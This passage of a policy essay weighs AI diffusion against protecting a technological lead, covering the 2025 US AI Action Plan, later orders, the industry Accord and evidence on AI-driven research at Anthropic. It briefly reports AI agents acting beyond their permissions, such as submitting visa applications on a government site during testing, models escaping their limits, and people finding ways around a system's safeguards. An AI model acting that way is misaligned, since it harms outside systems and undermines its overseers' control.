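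Kang also thinks China may catch up, because rising productivity accounted for 78 percent of its growth between 1978 and 2007, a figure from Ding's book. But Ding reports that China's productivity growth then fell, from 2.8 percent in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after. He sees the wide use of AI as one of China's best chances of reversing the decline.

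Wei and Solingen ask in passing whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding does not address this in his reply. If AI systems could install themselves in a company and reorganise its work, a country would need far fewer trained engineers to benefit from them.

### Limits on speed at each stage

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt that AI will spread on its own. They describe separate limits on how fast AI methods improve, developers build applications with them, and people adopt those applications.

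Developing new AI methods takes chips, money and new ideas. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular approaches, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's language models. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas catch on less easily in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might one day speed up research on methods without limit, but they think a gradual rise in automation is more likely.

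AI applications often have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better technology allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road. In office work, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy concerns keep it from sharing some of the rest, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector or even each company.

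Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who bought electric motors saved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Companies could work these out only by trial and error.

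Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Some hospitals moved faster and adopted a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Delays can protect patients, so a policy that tried to remove all of them would do harm.

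The comparison with electricity has limits, because an electrified factory needed new machinery and often a new building, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a product can reach everyone on its release day, but people still need time to change their habits and learn where it goes wrong. They also warn against judging practical value by test scores. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the judgement that legal work requires.

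Ding supports the case for adoption by explaining which countries gain from a general-purpose technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor support it by explaining why the gains take so long.

### Waiting for the singularity

*The AI Trilemma*, a February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the expectation of a sudden leap in AI. Anyone who expects such a leap may see little reason to struggle with adoption now. The trilemma is that the United States wants to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals partly conflict.

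Mallaby explained the argument in June in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. The singularity in the title is an intelligence explosion that puts the leader permanently out of reach. Believers in it expect the resulting models to work out for themselves how to help each company or army. If they are right, adoption efforts today look pointless. A ministry planning to spend three years redesigning its procedures around today's models could instead wait for a model that would do the redesigning.

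Mallaby calls this belief a delusion. He expects arguments inside every organisation about whether customers must agree to the use of their data, who is liable when something goes wrong and how closely people should supervise the system. A more intelligent model would not settle these arguments, because they concern permission and responsibility. Even after a laboratory has a brilliant system running on its own computers, a country also needs data centres and electricity to run it across the economy.

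These frictions slow down ministries, banks and hospitals more than AI laboratories, so an intelligence explosion could begin while insurers are still debating liability. Mallaby's argument is stronger as a warning against waiting. An organisation that waits will lose years of smaller gains if the explosion never comes. Even if it does, experience of supervising weaker systems will probably still be useful.

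Mallaby and Ding agree that wide use matters more than reaching the frontier first, but they have different impressions of China. After spending eight days in four Chinese cities in March 2026, Mallaby described companies intent on practical applications, including Huawei, whose AI cameras help inspect the bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing. He claims no expertise on the country. Ding considers high-speed rail and consumer services such as mobile payments to be among the few areas where China has deployed technology on a large scale, and he thinks the rest of its business sector has been slow to adopt digital tools.

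The difference affects how urgent adoption policy looks. Ding told senators in 2023 to "keep calm", partly because he and two co-authors believed that Chinese language models were years behind. By June 2026, Mallaby put the gap at eight months. A narrower gap at the frontier removes one of Ding's reasons for calm and leaves the United States more dependent on using AI well, though it does not contradict his theory.

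### When breadth beats a lead

A country with weaker AI can gain more from it if more of its workers use it. In a hypothetical country A, which has the better models, AI raises the output of each worker who uses it by 10 percent, and 20 percent of workers use it. In country B, the gain per user is only 8 percent, but 40 percent of workers use AI. If all workers in a country start with the same output, the overall gain is the gain per user multiplied by the share of workers who use AI, which is 2.0 percent for A and 3.2 percent for B.

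A's models are a quarter better than B's, but B's adoption rate is twice as high. If adoption stays the same, A overtakes B only when its gain per user rises above 16 percent, twice B's 8 percent. A could also overtake B with its present models by raising its adoption above 32 percent. The table shows the results for several invented cases.

| Case | Gain per user | Share of workers using AI | Overall gain |
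|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| B at the start | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
| A spreads its present models | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| A doubles its gain per user | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Only half of A's users switch to the better model | 15% on average | 20% | 3.0% |
| B also doubles its gain per user | 16% | 40% | 6.4% |

A large enough jump at the frontier puts A ahead, but only if its users switch to the new model. If half of them keep working as before, A remains behind. A also loses its advantage if B soon obtains a comparable model, because B's wider adoption then multiplies the larger gain. B's lead over A grows from 1.2 percentage points at the start to 2.4 after both countries have improved. The value of the jump therefore depends on catch-up difficulty, which is how long it takes and how much it costs a follower to match a new frontier capability.

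The example assumes that every user in a country gains equally, but the people with most to gain may adopt first. B can stay ahead even if later users gain much less. If the first half of its users gain 8 percent, B exceeds A's original 2.0 percent as long as the second half gain more than 2 percent. The size of each economy also matters, as Kang's argument about Japan suggests. If A's economy is 100 units and B's is 60, A gains 2.0 units and B gains 1.92, so A adds slightly more output although B's productivity rises faster.

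The multiplication no longer works if the main benefits of AI stop depending on ordinary workers using it. If AI systems carry out research themselves, or a small cyber unit can use AI to disable an enemy's networks, the share of office workers using AI is a poor guide to the result. A lead could then be worth far more than the table indicates.

Ding limits his own claim similarly, telling the senators that it concerned economic competition and long-run growth and had less bearing on other ways AI affects national security. A government may be right to put innovation first when it assesses military power, control over supply chains or international prestige. But he adds that even the first army to field an advanced system can be slow to spread it through its units.

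### From the theory to policy

Ding advises the United States to speed up its own adoption of AI and worry less about holding China back. He believes the country is well placed to win a contest over diffusion, but that its policymakers are fixated on stopping advanced innovations from leaking to China. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he says that even politicians who cannot plan decades ahead can avoid harming their own side. Turning away Chinese students, for example, would reduce the supply of AI engineers in the United States.

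In his Senate testimony, Ding recommends more support for community colleges that train AI workers, and government funding for technology centres and advisory services that help small businesses adopt AI. He also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which helped provide balanced assessments of technology from 1972 to 1995, to give the government a sounder view of where the United States and China stand. The same testimony describes shortages of advanced chips as an obstacle for Chinese developers, and he doesn't say that restrictions have no effect.

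Another argument for adoption rests on the prediction that no lead will last. In their Biden-era essay *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt predict that the American advantage in algorithms will fade as researchers change employers, spies steal models and open-source developers share their work. They consider the lead in chips safer but still unreliable, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. Unlike Ding's theory, this argument fails if the United States can protect its lead.

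Schneider and Mittelsteadt want the government to identify which existing laws apply to AI, so that firms know their legal obligations and Congress can find needless obstacles. They support a proposal to let the Food and Drug Administration approve organisations that develop medical software rather than individual products, because AI products change too often for case-by-case approval. They also want public agencies to use AI in their own work. Such measures may not speed up adoption in practice, but Schneider and Mittelsteadt cite research by the political scientist Helen Milner and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that links the speed of diffusion to regulation and institutions.

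Supporters of adoption disagree about training. Ding wants colleges to prepare more people for AI work, while Schneider and Mittelsteadt warn against spending too much on courses tied to one technology, because nobody knows which skills will matter. They would rather have students practise learning unfamiliar tools, as computer science students do when they switch programming languages between terms. Ding's history partly supports both ideas, since the successful countries trained people in the technology of the day but changed the form of training with each revolution.

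They also disagree about regulation. Schneider and Mittelsteadt oppose licences for AI because they expect licensing to raise prices and protect established firms. But they favour transparency rules and public spending on AI safety, partly to prevent a backlash that could slow adoption further. Ding rejects the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead. Mallaby goes further and wants a federal authority to test every frontier model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines.

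Mallaby does not object to chip controls in themselves, either. He is happy for the United States to be more powerful than China, but worries more about criminals and terrorists obtaining dangerous models. He would therefore relax the controls somewhat if China agreed to help prevent that.

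## How the 2025 US AI Action Plan combined the two, and what followed

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text of all three.

Early coverage presented the plan largely as an adoption document. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, noted that it focused heavily on removing obstacles to innovation and adoption. Much of the text supports this reading. The White House blamed AI's unused potential on "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis. But the plan also proposes new controls on chipmaking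 equipment, data centres that could resist the most capable state attackers, and tests of how frontier models might help people build weapons.

### Both families in one plan

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. The table sorts the main ones and lists any presidential order or public funding that supports them, including later additions. A dash means the audit reports neither.

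| Family | Recommendation | Order or money |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A purchasing system that lets any agency choose among AI models | July 2025 order on bias in the models agencies buy |
| Adoption | AI tools and training for federal staff who could use them | — |
| Adoption | AI skills and retraining for workers | April 2025 orders on education and trades; about $50 million in grants |
| Adoption | Test sites and trials in sectors such as health care and farming | National Science Foundation grants |
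| Adoption | Automation of priority work in the Defense Department | June 2026 national security memorandum |
| Lead protection | Location checks on advanced chips | — |
| Lead protection | Export controls on parts of chipmaking machines | — |
| Lead protection | Standards for high-security data centres | June 2026 national security memorandum |
| Lead protection | Tests of frontier models for security risks | June 2026 order on voluntary testing |
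| Lead protection | Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | — |
| Both | Faster permits, federal land and a stronger grid | July 2025 order; about $1.9 billion for power lines |
| Both | Research on interpretability and control | — |
| Both | Cyber defence of critical infrastructure | June 2026 order |
| Both | Exports of complete AI systems to allies | July 2025 order |

Like a stronger grid, several other measures serve both aims. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces a particular output, supports adoption because armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. That was the White House's main reason for wanting it, but laboratories also need the research to keep control of advanced models. Better cyber defence protects hospitals as well as model weights. Exporting American AI spreads its use abroad, and the White House hoped it would also keep allies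 from depending on a rival's technology.

The plan's headings do not reliably describe its contents. The proposal to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects appears under "Enable AI Adoption", next to a proposal to compare how widely American and rival security services use AI. The White House evidently wanted to track both frontier development and the spread of the technology.

The plan's reasons for testing frontier models also differ from the usual argument for protecting a lead. It predicts that the risks in American models will be a preview of what adversaries will soon possess. On this reasoning, rivals will catch up, and a lead gives the government early warning of the risks. The plan does not require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, which is the information Chan and colleagues most want governments to have.

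### What the companies had asked for

The White House had invited public comments in February 2025, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Meyer (2025) compared the proposals of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google and found that they differed widely on regulation and on how to counter China.

Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI, which it likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In its website summary, Anthropic was less cautious and simply expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, an online summary, lists its requests:

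- stronger government capacity to test models
- tighter export controls
- security standards for laboratories
- infrastructure for 50 gigawatts of power, about 4 percent of US grid capacity
- faster adoption of AI in government
- better tracking of AI's economic effects

The first three requests fit the forecast closely, since a company that expects such a system within two years has good reason to want it tested and guarded. The company also asked for faster government adoption, which shows that it did not want agencies to wait for better models, even though it expected them soon.

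OpenAI's requests are harder to match to a belief about how AI will develop. OpenAI (2025) said the world was on the doorstep of an "Intelligence Age", yet it wanted the federal government to work with developers on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It also asked for an export control strategy for American AI systems. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and mainly fears a Chinese victory could consistently want few rules at home, and so could someone who expects slow diffusion and thinks rules will slow it further. A developer that would have to pay for compliance has a reason to oppose rules whichever outcome it expects.

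The company's most contested request was for federal law to override state AI laws. State legislatures were considering more than 781 AI bills at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Just Security's roundup of the comments groups Google with OpenAI as critics of fragmented state rules. Google's complaint is compatible with any forecast of AI progress, because a company with products in 50 states would prefer one set of rules even if AI stopped improving.

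The White House gave each side part of what it wanted. It recommended limiting federal AI funds for states with burdensome rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development.

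### Three orders and no timetable

The plan does not bind agencies, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out. It sets no deadlines and allocates no funding. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, expected agencies to carry it out within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, giving some of its recommendations more force. In one, he told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and their power supplies and to offer federal land for them. Qualifying projects can use FAST-41, a process in which agencies coordinate their reviews of large projects and publish a timetable for each. In another, he set up a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, models and applications, and gave companies 90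 days to submit proposals.

The third order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerned the language models that agencies buy. The plan likewise recommends contracting only with developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with new purchasing and transparency requirements (Felt and Pan, 2026, in *Governance of AI*).

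None of these orders dealt with chip controls, the security of model weights or tests of frontier models. The administration had already abandoned the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In the summer of 2025, the recommendations for protecting the US lead were therefore the least supported by government action.

### Thirteen months of delivery

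A Wilson Center audit found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress. The audit could not check the remaining 33 from public records, though some of that work may be secret, especially in intelligence and security. A recommendation could count as completed once an agency had published a document. The audit found that the administration's record was strongest where a department could act by publishing something, and weaker where success depended on construction, new funds or agreements with companies and foreign governments.

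Government purchasing was among the clearest successes. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, set up a service called USAi and negotiated discounted or simplified access to commercial models. Agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, 445 of them in high-impact work, according to Felt and Pan. These figures don't measure how well the uses work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

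On skills, the Labor Department published a guide to AI literacy, opened a website for AI apprenticeships and announced the $50 million for retraining. The National Science Foundation put $380 million into a network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely. A related scheme has given more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students access to computing and other AI resources. The audit found much less evidence that workers had completed training.

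The Defense Department launched a strategy to accelerate its use of AI in January 2026, but understaffed the office meant to make that use reliable. The GAO reported in October that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The AI Action Plan recommends continuing to refine the department's responsible-AI frameworks, and the GAO argued that filling the posts would help the department adopt AI faster.

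Infrastructure moved more slowly. A data-centre expansion in Richmond and a campus in Ohio entered the FAST-41 process, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for a first round of projects. It also offered the $1.9 billion for power-line upgrades. By August 2026, there was still no public evidence that the plan had produced finished data centres, added power or shorter waits. The Wilson Center blames the general difficulty of building in the United States rather than the administration. But these recommendations were meant to make building easier, so that difficulty only partly excuses the slow progress.

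The export programme had drawn 78 applications, but 13 months after the order the Commerce Department had not publicly named any priority packages. The federal market for trading computing capacity, which was meant to help small companies and academics rent chips without long contracts, did not appear.

Lead-protection policies had a mixed record. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess the cyber abilities of another. Nobody outside government can tell what agencies did with the findings. A draft document on data-centre security identified threats and offered basic recommendations. The administration made no major revision to the inherited export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the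 audit, although it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It also produced no new enforcement system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which the plan recommends as a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks.

### How 2026 moved oversight up the agenda

The government soon had to pay more attention to frontier AI than the plan had. In March 2026, Anthropic leaders told the White House that their new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people cited by the Wilson Center. On 2 June, Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a review of US policy. The order explicitly bars its use to create compulsory licences or approvals.

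Within days, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to speed up their access to advanced models, plan for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. These measures cover both policy families. That month, the administration temporarily barred non-US persons from an Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards. Officials had previously aimed export controls at chips and machines, but this time they applied one to a model. The administration preferred voluntary cooperation but was evidently willing to use compulsion when a particular system alarmed it.

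By late July, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House had departed from the plan in its response to security weaknesses. They thought the plan's emphasis on national security had been prescient, but that the government's approach was causing market uncertainty. The Hugging Face attack also made loss of control a practical concern for officials.

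### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another executive order, and six companies joined a voluntary agreement with the administration (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. They accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a company that breaks one risks its reputation but not a fine. The White House was already considering whether to turn them into regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

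The companies had no public deadlines until they met officials on 3 December. They then agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, they are to announce how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

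Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the controls cover cyber and biological security and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The companies also stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. An auditor hired by 31 December could start work a month before the minimum standards for the controls are ready.

### The Super Intelligence Force

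On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. Its members have 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. If the count began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

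The June order left open whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, and the reported charter includes that question. Clayton seemed sympathetic to such a requirement. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying on 17 October, of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was speaking after news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing between May and August.

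At its first meeting, the task force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton also raised espionage, citing an OpenAI employee charged with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, also a Democratic member, asked whether it would produce real protections or publicity.

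### State laws on reporting and audits

By then, states required more oversight than Washington did. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which gives the state a partial view of what happens before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers passed S.B. 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq.

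The administration meanwhile tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws to challenge and linked the review to federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force solely to bring such challenges. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House, offers a possible compromise. It would combine federal transparency rules and outside audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. State supporters of the bill would have to trust that federal inspectors will be at least as strict as state inspectors.

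### Beliefs about AGI

Officials rarely said when they expected AGI or whether they believed in an intelligence explosion. The plan's three pillars mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. On the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Kratsios said that the real AI revolution would come from what people do with frontier systems. Both statements fit the diffusion view.

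Trump has said AI could be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but he could believe that and still expect the change to take decades. Despite its title, his September order does not show how soon he expects it, because the order made "super intelligence" the government's official name for all AI, however limited the system. When Clayton said that superintelligence "amplifies" existing cyber threats, he was describing present dangers.

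The administration's choices also suggest that it did not plan around an imminent intelligence explosion. Its early orders promoted data centres, exports and purchasing, and it tightened oversight after models displayed dangerous cyber skills or escaped their limits. It could have done both without believing that AI will soon automate research. But policy also reflects lobbying, legal powers and budgets, and the public cannot see what intelligence agencies are doing about foreign frontier projects. The June order is the strongest evidence because it covers at most the last 30 days before a model's release, and on the explosion view the dangerous period can begin earlier.

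## Which process the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports

When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan told *The New York Times* that the United States was giving away its advantage. In January, Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that much of the decision depends on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They wanted tighter controls if it accelerates. A February commentary from Brookings, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), starts from the same question but favours looser controls.

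### The Brookings argument and its premise

If superintelligence is a few years away and requires chips that only American companies can supply, delaying China for those years could give the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, strict controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers. Under the policy that Brookings defends, exports to China still cannot exceed half of what American customers buy, sellers must check that the chips will not go to military users, and the US government takes 25 percent of the price.

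This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a government may want to limit China's computing power for military reasons even if superintelligence is decades away.

The factual premise is weaker. Brookings wrote that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the leading models had become commodities. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, progress at the frontier had sped up. The best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many tests on one scale, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Brookings may have been right that simply enlarging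 models was bringing smaller gains, but it overlooked the gains from other methods, which also need chips.

Later results do not fit a stall either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tests can measure. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that models were taking months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

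Brookings's claim about models as commodities has more support. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the formula used for chess ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of comparisons. Anthropic led the Chinese company DeepSeek by 79 points, which means winning about 61 percent. Still, two models can give equally pleasing answers to everyday questions but differ greatly on work that takes an expert several days.

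Evidence that AI progress has not stalled does not settle the policy, because progress can continue without superintelligence being near. Narayanan and Kapoor never assumed that progress would stall. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they criticised readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, and wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of that view. The test results that undermine the Brookings case for looser chip controls would not undermine a case based on slow diffusion.

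### How much AI research AI now does

Outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies choose to publish to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development, because test scores do not measure this. In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Epoch AI developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

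Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, and reached AL5 in none of it. Anthropic reported these figures itself, drawing on its Slack messages and other internal documents and using its own models to rate the work.

The index measures who does the work. If Claude takes over a task that a person would have finished in the same time, the index rises but research goes no faster. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Anthropic itself found in September that AI had not produced a sustained twofold speed-up.

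Companies' judgements on this question have sometimes rested on little evidence. Early in 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research dangerously. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out, the model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

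### From faster work to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output, even though coding is only part of their job. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic's employees gave a higher estimate, reporting that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

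A laboratory whose researchers work four times as fast does not make progress four times as fast, because experiments still need compute and people still have to check results. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, which is only slightly more than Anthropic saw.

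In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. In November, METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

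This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's September finding, which concerned only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.6. METR's work is hard to check because Anthropic removed parts of the public report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Some of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

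| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% to 26% in six months | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code added per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic's employees, about themselves |
| Total output per researcher | More than 2 times | Kwa, from Anthropic's figure for code |
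| Pace of AI progress | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR, from data Anthropic supplied |

Every result in the table depends on Anthropic's data, and other developers may not have seen the same effect. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), judged the company's results on real research tasks to be flat. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

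### Whether the loop sustains itself

A twofold speed-up is not yet an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the compute for training stopped growing. It combines three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI improves with better algorithms, and how much better AI adds to research effort.

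In past data, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. That adds about seven ECI points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort again, which requires each point to raise it by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

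To estimate the actual gain, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. They consider a fourfold gain very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point.

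But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 percent. The threshold is uncertain too. The yearly tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. One estimate for all stages of development is tenfold a year. If nothing else changed, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding by AI suggests that effort has been growing faster. The calculation therefore gives only weak support to the view that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

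A shortage of compute could also stop the loop. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, tried to measure how far AI companies can replace experiments with more research labour. They looked at how companies' use of each changed with relative prices. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they warn of a shortage of compute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The question matters because, by one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

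There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly in very large models. One analysis found that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. If so, automated researchers could discover excellent methods but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them.

### Slow returns outside the laboratories

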